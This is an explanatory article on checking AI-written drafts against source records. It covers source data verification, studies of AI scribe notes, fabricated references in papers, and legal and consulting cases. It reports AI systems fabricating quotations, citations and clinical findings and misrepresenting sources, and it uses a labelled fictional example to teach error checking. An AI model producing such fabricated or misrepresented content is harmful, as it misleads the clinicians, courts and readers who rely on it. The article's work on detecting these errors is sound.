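# Checking AI outputs against source records: what human review means and how deep it should go

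## What does it mean to check AI text against its source?

Human review of AI output means that a person examines what an AI system has written before anyone relies on it. Hospitals, law firms, consultancies and research groups use language models (programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next) to draft documents, and rules on their use commonly require such a review. But people use the word "review" for very different kinds of checking. One reviewer reads the draft through and judges whether it is complete, well organised and believable. Another compares the draft, statement by statement, with the lab results, judgments, filings or papers it is based on.

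A *source record* is the primary data a statement rests on, such as a lab result, a recording, a judgment, a table in a filing or a cited paper. A *claim* is the smallest statement in a text that can be true or false on its own, such as one number, one quotation or one citation. *Review of form* means reading a text for format, completeness, tone and plausibility without opening the source records. A *source check* means comparing a claim with its source record and noting whether they agree.

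Reviewers check for three kinds of error. A *fabrication* is content with no source record, such as a court case that does not exist. A *misrepresentation* is a claim that cites a real source record but does not match it. An *omission* is something in the source record that the text should include but does not.

### A paragraph that reads well

Suppose a consulting firm asks a language model to draft part of a report on patient falls for a hospital board. The firm supplies the hospital's incident register, a staff memo, the transcripts of all three interviews it held, and a folder of research papers. The example is fictional throughout, including the hospital, the figures and the paper. The model returns this paragraph, with a small table under it:

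> Hourly nursing rounds have made Harrow Vale Hospital safer. The hospital introduced them in March 2024, and the rate of patient falls dropped from 6.1 per 1,000 bed days in 2023 to 4.8 in 2024. This fits the research. Larsen and Obi (2021) found that hourly rounds cut falls by 30%. The manager of the geriatric ward called the rounds "the biggest safety improvement I have seen in ten years".

| Year | Falls | Bed days | Falls per 1,000 bed days |
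|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 434 | 71,200 | 6.1 |
| 2024 | 351 | 73,100 | 4.8 |

A reviewer who reads for form will find little to object to. The paragraph opens with its main point, its figures have units, its tone suits a board, and the text matches the table. A conscientious reviewer might even check the arithmetic and find that 434 falls over 71,200 bed days does come to 6.1 per thousand. An effect of 30% is large but not absurd, and a ward manager could easily have said something like what the paragraph attributes to one. The paragraph passes even though the reviewer has not been lazy, because nobody could spot the errors from the page alone without already knowing the hospital's figures or the paper.

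### The source check, step by step

A second reviewer takes the same paragraph and keeps the firm's folder open.

1. Split the text into claims. A sentence is usually too large a unit. The draft's second sentence holds three claims (a start date and two rates), and a single verdict on it would hide which of them is wrong. *VeriFact* (2025), which describes software that checks AI-written clinical text against patients' health records, uses "atomic claims" to get round this problem, and reports that extracting all of them consistently is a difficulty of its own. Each claim must also make sense alone. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give the example "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check without knowing who he was and when. The checkable version is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music*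 came out. The Harrow Vale text yields five claims. Its opening sentence is a conclusion and needs separate treatment, and the counts in the table go with the rates they produce.

2. Locate the source record for each claim. The rates should be in the register, the start date in the memo, the quotation in a transcript. For the citation, the record is the paper itself and not some other article's summary of it. Sometimes the reviewer finds no record, and this is a different result from finding a record that disagrees. *VeriFact* keeps the two apart with the labels "Not Addressed" and "Not Supported". When a patient is new to a hospital and the old files have not arrived, the software marks much of the text "Not Addressed", even where patient and doctor both know the facts. A missing record therefore calls for more searching before anyone speaks of fabrication. In the Harrow Vale case the search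 ends quickly, because the firm held only three interviews and has all three transcripts.

3. Compare value, unit, date and context. Rashkin and colleagues offer a handy test: take the claim *s* and the passage *P*, and ask whether a reader would affirm "According to P, s". The figure 6.1 is in the register, with the right unit, but in the row for 2022. A reviewer who searches the file for "6.1" and stops at the first hit will pass it. The 30% is in Larsen and Obi's paper too, as the drop in how often patients rang for a nurse. Falls went down by 7%, with a margin of error wide enough to include no effect at all. Some claims need a calculation before any comparison is possible. Rashkin and colleagues mention a total running time for three films, which appears nowhere in the source and which the checker has to add up from the separate times. A reviewer can also work out the answer from the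 source record before seeing the AI's answer, which makes the comparison an *independent check*.

4. Write down the result. For each claim the reviewer notes which record it rests on, what the record contains and whether the two agree. A colleague can then repeat the check, and a blank row shows a claim that nobody has looked at.

5. Read the record in the other direction. Every step so far starts from the draft, so none of them can find what the draft leaves out. The reviewer now goes through the register and asks what a hospital board would need to know from it. One column counts falls that caused a fracture or a head injury. There were 11 in 2023 and 19 in 2024. A paragraph about safety should not be silent on that. This step takes more judgment than the others, since the register also gives the hour and the ward of every fall, and nobody would call it an omission to leave those out.

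The reviewer's notes look like this:

| Claim | Source record | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds began in March 2024 | Staff memo | Start date of 4 March 2024 | Agrees |
| 6.1 falls per 1,000 bed days in 2023 | Incident register | 6.1 for 2022, 5.3 for 2023 | Wrong year |
| 4.8 falls per 1,000 bed days in 2024 | Incident register | 4.8 for 2024 | Agrees |
| Larsen and Obi found 30% fewer falls | The paper | 30% fewer calls for a nurse, 7% fewer falls, possibly no effect | Misrepresentation |
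| Ward manager's quotation | Three interview transcripts | No such sentence | Fabrication |
| None (absent from the draft) | Incident register | Falls with serious injury: 11 in 2023, 19 in 2024 | Omission |

Three of the five claims fail. The wrong-year figure is also a misrepresentation by the definition above, and it makes the rate appear to fall by about 9% instead of 21%. Because the example paragraph is invented, it doesn't show how often real drafts contain errors.

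Suppose the reviewer had had time to check only the start date and the two rates. *Coverage*, the share of a text's claims that someone checks against the source, would have been three out of five. The *detection rate*, the share of examined wrong claims that the reviewer flags, would have been 100%, because the reviewer would have caught the one wrong claim among those three. The invented quotation and the misread paper would still have gone to the board. The *residual error* is the wrong claims that remain after review, and it can be high when coverage is low, even if the reviewer catches every wrong claim they examine.

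### Why good prose used to count for something

Readers can reasonably treat good form as weak evidence that a person's work is accurate, and noticing it takes no extra effort. Someone who hands in a tidy paragraph with the right units and a properly formatted citation has probably spent time with the material, and people who write carefully also tend to check their figures. This doesn't hold for a language model, which can write just as smoothly when no record supports a sentence as when one does.

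Research on scientific papers gives some idea of how much less reliable writing style has become as a sign of quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) and used a statistical detector to identify those whose abstracts showed signs of AI assistance. For preprints from 2023 onwards, they measured writing complexity by sentence and word length and checked whether each paper had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but with a worse chance among papers that had them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

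The study is not conclusive about source checking. Publication is a rough measure of quality and shows little about whether each number matches its record. The detector makes mistakes, and Kusumegi and colleagues state that they have not identified a cause. Their data also predate the current models. But evidence from a quite different setting supports the same conclusion.

On Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for short jobs, workers apply with a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that employers would pay considerably more for workers with customised applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some members a button that writes the letter for them. Across more than five million applications, the correlation between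 how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the button, because employers could not tell which workers had used it.

When the cover letters stopped being informative, employers gave more weight to the platform's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs, and the score's correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. A source check similarly relies on a record outside the text, though the parallel is loose because cover letters are not factual reports.

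Reviewing a draft's form is still useful for finding faults. A draft that contradicts itself or leaves half the question unanswered is flawed no matter who or what produced it. But passing this review is no longer useful evidence that the draft's content is correct.

### Agreement, truth and soundness

A source check can establish only that the text agrees with the record, which is one of at least three things people mean by "verified."

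Checking text against a record does not establish whether the record is true. Suppose the night staff at Harrow Vale do not log a fall when the patient gets up unhurt. The figure of 4.8 then matches the register but is still wrong for the hospital. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude this problem from their test, taking the source as given and leaving its quality, and the factual truth of the statement, to other methods.

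*Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes discrepancies from errors. A discrepancy is a difference between two values, either or both of which may be wrong, while an error is a departure from the truth. Checking a draft against its source finds discrepancies. Usually the draft is wrong, but sometimes the record needs to be corrected.

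Checking also means asking whether the conclusion follows from the figures. Even if every number in the Harrow Vale paragraph were corrected, its opening sentence, that hourly rounds have made the hospital safer, would not follow. The register shows the rate of falls dropping from 6.1 to 5.3 between 2022 and 2023, before the rounds existed, and then more slowly, from 5.3 to 4.8, afterwards. Serious injuries went up. No single row of the register contradicts the sentence, so a reviewer who only checks claims one by one may let it stand. Someone has to judge what the figures can support, which requires knowledge of the subject as well as access to the folder.

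### Source data verification in clinical trials

Clinical trials have long used these distinctions. When a patient in a drug trial has a blood test, the result goes into the patient's medical record, and someone at the hospital then copies it into the case report form, which the hospital uses to report data to the trial's sponsor. Copying produces mistakes. *Source data verification* means comparing the reported data with the medical record or other original to see whether they match. Hamidi and colleagues trace its earliest reported use to 1746.

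The usual definition of source data verification comes from the international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6. The purpose of verification, in the words Hamidi and colleagues quote, is to ensure that reported trial data are "accurate, complete, and verifiable from source documents". The current edition, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), names source data verification as one method of monitoring a trial. Its glossary does not define the term, but the guideline describes how monitors check the accuracy, completeness and consistency of the reported data against the source records. They may check samples, and they should confirm that the data marked as most critical in the monitoring plan are consistent with the source.

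The glossary defines source records as original documents or data, or certified copies of them, in any medium. These include medical charts, pharmacy and laboratory records, participants' own entries, and readings from wearable devices.

The guideline has separate rules for the quality of source records and their agreement with reported data. Investigators must keep source records that are "attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete", and any change must leave the original entry visible. Reported data should be consistent with the source records, or the investigator should explain the discrepancy. The option to explain matters because the source record itself may be wrong.

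Trials also have a version of review of form. *Eurythmy therapy versus slow movement fitness in the treatment of fatigue*, the plan for a trial with breast cancer patients, has software check the entries for completeness and plausibility, and deals with the source documents under another heading. A check like the software's would catch a blood pressure of 1,200, but only a look at the patient's file would catch a reading of 120 that belongs to someone else. *Randomized adaptive assessment of post COVID syndrome treatments (RAPID)*, another trial plan, therefore requires that staff be able to trace everything in the electronic report form to a document in the patient's file, and gives monitors access to those documents.

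Trialists could truthfully say that they had verified all data against the source, but Hamidi and colleagues say it was a mistake to conclude, as people usually did, that the data were therefore correct. The source may be wrong, and the people doing the comparison miss things. People in the field have long disputed how much of a trial's data monitors need to verify.

An AI draft is in one way harder to check than a case report form. The form has fixed fields, so the monitor knows what each entry should contain and roughly where in the file to look, and a missing value shows up as a blank. With an AI draft, the reviewer has to list the claims, find the records, and notice what is missing without any blank fields to show it.

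### What organisations tell their staff

Guidance for office workers is rarely this detailed, but some of it separates the two kinds of review. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* first tells staff to check whether a response makes sense, which is a review of form. This covers whether the response is on topic, coherent and consistent, answers the question in full, and has the right level of detail and a suitable tone. Under a separate heading, "Review for accuracy", it warns that AI tools can produce convincing, well-written text that is false. It tells staff to verify names, dates, numbers, references to laws and policies, quotations and citations, using primary and authoritative sources such as original documents or data. It adds that links in an output may lead nowhere or to unrelated material.

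This is most of a source check in plain language, but it lacks the last step. Staff judge completeness by reading the output, and they are not told to go back to the original document to look for what the output left out.

Other guidance is vaguer. The Australian Department of Finance's document, which Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* dates to March and April 2026, tells staff to verify outputs, review all of them, and seek a second opinion or escalate "if something seems off". That last instruction would not help with the Harrow Vale paragraph, because nothing in it seems off.

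Accountants can be stricter. In Accounting Today's *False info, real problems*, Denny Ard of the accounting firm Forvis Mazars describes a policy that requires reviewers to confirm that the content reflects the underlying data, that summaries are faithful to the original, that citations are correct and current, and that no material fact is missing. The policy explicitly rules out approving work just because it sounds reasonable. The firm also trains its people to watch for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Higher-risk audits get a further review by a partner or managing director from outside the team. These audits form a *risk tier*, a class of outputs that get the same depth of review because errors in them would do similar harm.

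The same article describes how another firm, Armanino, builds review into its software. At each stage, the person responsible ticks a box to confirm that they have reviewed the work and agree with its conclusions. This ensures that a named person takes responsibility at every stage, but it doesn't show which records that person opened, if any. For that, the firm would need to keep something like the reviewer's table above, with a row for each claim and the record that someone compared it with.

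## How often are AI drafts wrong, and what gets past review?

The "error rate" of AI text can mean the share of drafts that contain errors before review, or the share of finished documents that still contain errors after someone has approved them. The gap between the two would show how much reviewers catch only if someone counted the errors in the same documents before and after review. None of the studies below includes such counts. Their figures for drafts come mostly from medicine and their figures for approved documents come from science, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

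### Clinic notes judged from memory

Most of the evidence on drafts concerns AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinic note. The University of California, Davis tried one in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with it and assessed 356 of the drafts. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

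| Type of error | Drafts affected | Share of 356 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% | 7 |
| Hallucination (content nobody discussed) | 41 | 11.5% | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (something from the visit, wrongly included or attributed) | 33 | 9.3% | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1% | 2 |

About two thirds of the drafts (242) raised no concerns. Most errors were mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another said a patient had diabetes when the patient did not.

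The physicians made these judgments from memory. They assessed drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, though a quarter of the assessments came more than 21 hours later. The survey asked whether the draft left out anything they would have written themselves. They were given no recording to compare with, and Taylor and colleagues list comparison with recorded transcripts as an improvement for future studies. Because the physicians had been in the room, their assessments were more than a review of form, but they were not a source check.

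Omissions are particularly hard to find from memory. Biro (2025) points out in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that a reader can recognise a wrong statement on the page but has to recall a missing one unprompted, which gets harder after seeing several more patients. The UC Davis figure of 18% is therefore probably too low.

Biro's own test gave a much higher error rate than UC Davis's. The researchers turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident read the physician's, with one of two commercial scribes drafting the note. The residents then checked the 44 drafts and found 127 errors in 31 of them (70%). Of these errors, 88 were omissions. The residents had just read the conversation aloud, which may explain part of the difference. They also counted some fairly small problems, such as a note with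 too much about steroid injections.

At UC Davis, the scribe's vendor supplied data on how much physicians edited 960 draft notes. In the median note, the physician changed 9% of the words. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians.

Physicians may have read the notes they didn't edit, and many drafts needed no correction. But the study did not match the edits with the errors. In the 356 assessed drafts, the physicians presumably fixed the errors they found. If serious errors were equally common in the other 7,189 drafts, about 380 of those contained one, and nobody knows how many of these the physicians caught. This estimate is rough because the physicians were volunteers and the assessed notes were not a random sample.

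### How the reviewer's standard changes the count

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared notes with full transcripts. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. No real patients took part. The consultations were 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 American outpatient encounters from a research collection, and 40 scenarios the researchers wrote.

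AI models did most of the checking. One model went over every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error on eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then read the note and the transcript, and were told to reject each possible error if they could defend doing so at all. A third model broke ties. This process upheld 618 errors, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) had at least one.

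Fox and colleagues then tested how much that figure depended on the instructions. They had one of the models judge 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 proposed errors, under a more lenient standard. The model now kept any proposed error, even a minor one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. In the table, Model A is the one that rejected more under the strict instruction.

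| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Model B alone | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, third breaks ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Model A alone | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

All four rows use the same notes and the same proposed errors, so a vendor could truthfully tell a hospital that the same product has an error rate of 28% or 97%.

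Fox and colleagues don't claim that either figure is the true one, but there is some reason to think the strict count is low. They showed two clinicians a mix of upheld and rejected errors without saying which was which. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But the two also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. The samples are too small to tell whether the models rejected real errors or clinicians simply tend to agree when shown a possible mistake.

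The scribes had no access to a patient record, and some of the errors were invented names, sexes and dates that a hospital's own system might have filled in correctly. Excluding those errors lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. Errors were less common in the scenarios the researchers wrote than in the recorded consultations, so the scenarios did not inflate the overall rate.

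Reported error rates also differ because some studies count per sentence and others per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study by researchers affiliated with a vendor, in which 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. That rate could still mean that about one note in three contains a hallucination. If a note has 30 sentences, each with an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that the note has at least one is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure.

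A high error rate also doesn't show that AI notes are worse than the ones they replace. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison. They cite another vendor's evaluation, which found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes of the same encounters. That vendor was assessing its own product, and its test may have been rather sensitive, since it found hallucinations in a fifth of physicians' notes. Still, a sensible baseline error rate for human-written notes is clearly above zero.

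### What the errors look like

Many of the errors in the scribe audit would be hard to notice from the note alone. Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one case the clinician had said that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the rash in an examination section. Another note recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording. A doctor who trusted that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

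The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication lists. One note recorded a paracetamol dose of one tablet at a time where the clinician had allowed two. The scribes also recorded plans as finished actions, such as an ECG "performed in clinic today" that the patient still had to book at reception. In one consultation the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but notes from two products recorded the splint as applied.

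Omissions made up only 23% of the errors upheld in Fox and colleagues' newer audit, compared with 83% for one product and 54% for the other in Biro's test. This may not mean that the scribes in the audit left out less. The models upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions, because leaving something out is easier to defend than making something up. They also rejected an omission if the missing fact appeared anywhere else in the note, even in a section where a reader wouldn't look for it. The audit and the UC Davis pilot have only one measure in common, the percentage of notes with at least one omission, and the results were similar, at 15.4% in the audit and 18% in the pilot.

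AI tools that answer questions from a folder of documents make a different kind of mistake. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok. The five questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to very specific details of particular court cases. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers.

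The tools invented several quotations, but most of their hallucinations were overinterpretations. They presented a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact and described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it supported that. One ChatGPT answer presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that was not in the document it cited. A reviewer who only confirms that the names, dates and figures appear in the source records would miss most of these misrepresentations.

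The test was small, one person did all the annotation, and newer models may do better than those tested in July and August 2025. Hagar and colleagues describe their results as directional, so "12 of 40" is more useful as a description of what goes wrong than as an estimate of how often.

### Twenty approved scribes in Ontario

Organisations also review AI products before buying them, and a product can pass that review despite obvious errors in its output. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 AI scribe vendors for doctors and other health workers. Each vendor submitted the notes its product wrote from the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings.

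All 20 vendors' notes had problems. Nine products fabricated content, such as a referral to therapy that nobody had mentioned or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

The evaluators had recorded these errors. The errors made little difference because the accuracy of the notes counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. There was no minimum mark for accuracy, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still won approval. Ontario relied on doctors to catch errors later. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had.

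These figures count products that erred at least once in two tests, so they don't show how often a given product errs. They are also becoming dated. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), Toronto consultant Will Falk objected that the evaluation took place several years ago and that better systems have since appeared. "Several years" seems too long, since the purchasing arrangement only began in April 2025. Participants in a discussion summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, said that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. But the newer notes that Fox and colleagues examined contain the same kinds of error, including wrong drugs and invented findings.

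### References to papers that do not exist

The best large-scale evidence on documents that people have already approved comes from scientific papers. Anyone can check whether the works in a paper's reference list exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

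Their software first extracted the title from each reference and looked for it in an index built from two large catalogues of academic work. This matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were not academic works or had titles that the software had extracted badly. A language model removed the non-academic items, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. It also cleaned up the titles for a second search, which reduced the share to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

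Some references still had no match, but this can happen without fabrication, since authors misspelled titles and cited obscure works long before language models existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before the models became common as a baseline. In a made-up example, if 1.5% of references had no match in the earlier period and 1.9% had none later, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to AI. The method estimates the total number of fabricated references without identifying which ones are fabricated.

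The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections would gain 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. Their data end in August, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing through December.

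The evidence that AI caused the rise is indirect but fairly strong. Non-existent references are more common in fields where more abstracts show signs of AI writing, and in individual papers that show those signs. Few papers have a mostly invented reference list, but many have one or two invented references among dozens of real ones. A reviewer who checks only a few references can easily miss them.

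Existing checks stopped only a minority of non-existent references. The papers that arXiv moderators rejected had a much higher rate of non-existent references than the papers they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references still got through. The moderators screen submissions but don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer reviewers and editors had approved the articles. The study does not show whether any of the reviewers or editors tried to look up the references.

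The estimate of 146,932 is probably low, partly because the researchers counted a title as valid if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that multiple papers had cited it. Google Scholar may list a non-existent work when several papers cite it, so this check can miss false references. A reviewer can make the same mistake by accepting a search result without opening the paper.

The study also cannot count misrepresentations, because the software checks only whether a work with the right title exists and doesn't compare the citing sentence with the work's findings. The misread Larsen and Obi paper in the Harrow Vale example would pass every stage of the search because the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues believe such misrepresentations are more common than non-existent references and harder to detect, but they have no count of them.

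In experiments from 2023 to 2025, which Zhao and colleagues cite, language models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. The share in published papers is far lower, but most references in those papers presumably never came from a language model, and nobody knows how many did. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't measure how many invented references authors removed.

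### A law firm's motion and its corrections

The clearest account of a failed review comes from Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm with strict rules. On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, wrote to the judge to apologise for incorrect citations and other errors, some of which AI had produced.

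The firm already had most of the commonly recommended safeguards. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked completion. The training warned about invented cases and inaccurate quotations and told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to independently check every answer and citation from an AI program. Dietderich wrote that the lawyers who prepared the motion had not followed these rules.

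The firm also had separate rules for reviewing legal citations in any document, whether or not AI had been used. Reviewers carried out that check but missed both the citations that AI had got wrong and other errors that appeared to be at least partly human. Dietderich's letter does not explain how they worked. They may have checked only the format of the citations, opened only some of the cases, or opened them all and missed the differences.

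The opposing lawyers found the errors. Dietderich thanked Boies Schiller Flexner, which Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* identifies as opposing counsel, for bringing them to his firm's attention. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to open every judgment the other side cites, but most documents that people write with AI don't get a reader with that kind of incentive.

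Press counts of the errors differ, but the letter includes a schedule that lists every correction by paragraph. Of its 42 entries, 21 concern the motion itself and 21 concern five other documents in the same case, which the firm reread after learning of the problem. The firm described the errors in those five documents as mostly clerical and did not believe AI had caused them. It would therefore be wrong to report 42 AI errors, and 21 would be a guess because the schedule does not separate AI's mistakes in the motion from human ones. Some entries contain several corrections, so the number of individual errors is higher than the number of entries.

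Many of the corrections keep the case name but change other details of the citation. A citation of *Soundview Elite* gets a new volume, page and year, and several citations of *BYJU's Alpha* get new page numbers. Some of the errors were substantive. The motion had quoted one court as finding that the defendants "obscured the disposition of estate assets", and the correction replaces this with a different quotation about a "cause for concern". A reviewer who checked only whether the cases existed would have missed the errors in the *Soundview Elite* and *BYJU's Alpha* citations.

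Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm was considering further changes to its training and review. More training might help, but the firm's rules were already clear, and its lawyers had been told repeatedly to check everything. The letter doesn't mention any requirement to record which cases they had opened. Without such a record, a supervisor would have had no easy way to see that the checking had not happened.

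### Other cases in courts and consulting

Legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on material made up by AI. He has suggested that the growth in such cases has levelled off, but other counts still show a rise. The disagreement is hard to settle because a case enters the record only after someone notices the error and a court deals with it. A flat count could mean that lawyers are checking more carefully, or that judges have stopped writing about every instance. There is also no count of all court filings written with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the number of cases.

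Outsiders have also found errors in consulting reports, though these have fewer hostile readers than court filings. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on the system that penalises people who miss their welfare obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model, and the department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but anyone who had relied on the first version would have had to check its references to find out which parts were based on real evidence.

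GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, claims that only 5 of the 45 citations in a KPMG report were accurate. GPTZero benefits commercially from findings like this, so the claim needs confirmation from someone who has opened the sources. The other 40 citations were not necessarily fabricated. A citation to a real source can be inaccurate because it gives the wrong author or year, because its link is dead, or because the source doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

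All these cases became known because an outsider checked. They prove that false material can get through review at large, well-funded firms, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because errors that no one has found go unreported.

### How much clinicians say they check

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, asked doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, how much they check AI output. They ran the survey between January and March 2026. Of the 126 people whose answers they analysed, 56 used AI at least weekly for clinical documents. Nearly all of these 56 used ChatGPT, mostly for discharge summaries and for referral or discharge letters.

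These 56 people said they verified an average of 70.3% of AI outputs line by line before putting them into the record. Almost two thirds (64.3%) had seen at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. Those who had seen such an error reported verifying 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the others. People who trusted the tools more reported verifying less, though the relationship was moderate and the survey cannot show which came first.

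The 70% is a share of outputs, such as whole letters or summaries, so it doesn't measure how many of the claims in them were checked. A doctor could read every line of a discharge summary and count it as verified without opening a single lab result. The survey had no question about what people compared the lines with.

The figure is also people's own estimate of their behaviour, which may be flattering. Nobody observed the checking or counted the errors that remained. Only 40% of the people the researchers invited were in the analysis, all of them at one centre, and those who check carefully may have been more willing to answer.

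Even taken at face value, the remaining 30% could have more than one explanation. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that experienced users may concentrate on the documents and passages where they expect mistakes and skim the rest. That would be a reasonable use of limited time if they are right about where the mistakes are. The scribe errors above give some reason to doubt that they are, because a plausible examination finding in a routine note is easy to skim past.

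## When do reviewers miss errors that read confidently?

The clinicians in Timișoara could report how often they checked, but not how well their checks worked, because nobody knew how many errors there were. Experimenters plant the errors themselves so they can measure the detection rate.

### Emissions figures with the table on the same screen

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Companies sort these emissions into three "scopes": direct emissions, emissions from the electricity they buy, and other indirect emissions along their value chain. Each screen showed one table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect.

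The researchers wrote the suggested figures themselves, without using AI, and based the wrong ones on the kinds of mistakes language models had made on such tables in earlier work. Experts had already determined the correct values. Every participant saw the same ten tables. The first three were used for a separate test of first impressions, so the accuracy results cover only the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

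Participants checked one claim at a time, with its source record in view. Coverage was therefore complete, and any error they missed was a failure of detection.

| Planted error | Share of checks that caught it |
|---|---|
| Garbled number, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| Real number from the table, but for the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the reporting rules | 31% |

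The Harrow Vale draft had the wrong-cell error, since 6.1 was in the register but belonged to 2022. Nearly a quarter of checks missed the wrong-cell error even though the table was small and on the screen. A reviewer who has to find the right row in a long register would probably do worse.

The reporting rules were on the screen too, at the bottom. For example, a figure had to cover the whole company and be an amount in tonnes rather than a percentage. Participants accepted most of the figures that broke the rules. They caught 31%, whereas tossing a coin would have caught half. They made the opposite mistake with a table from BlackBerry. The suggested figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and only 21% of participants got it right.

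These rates are based on a few tables. The 31% is probably based on only one, from the airline JetBlue, and a different rule in another table might have been easier to apply. Still, the gap between 31% and the other two rates is large enough to take seriously.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right value. The second group let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer correct ones.

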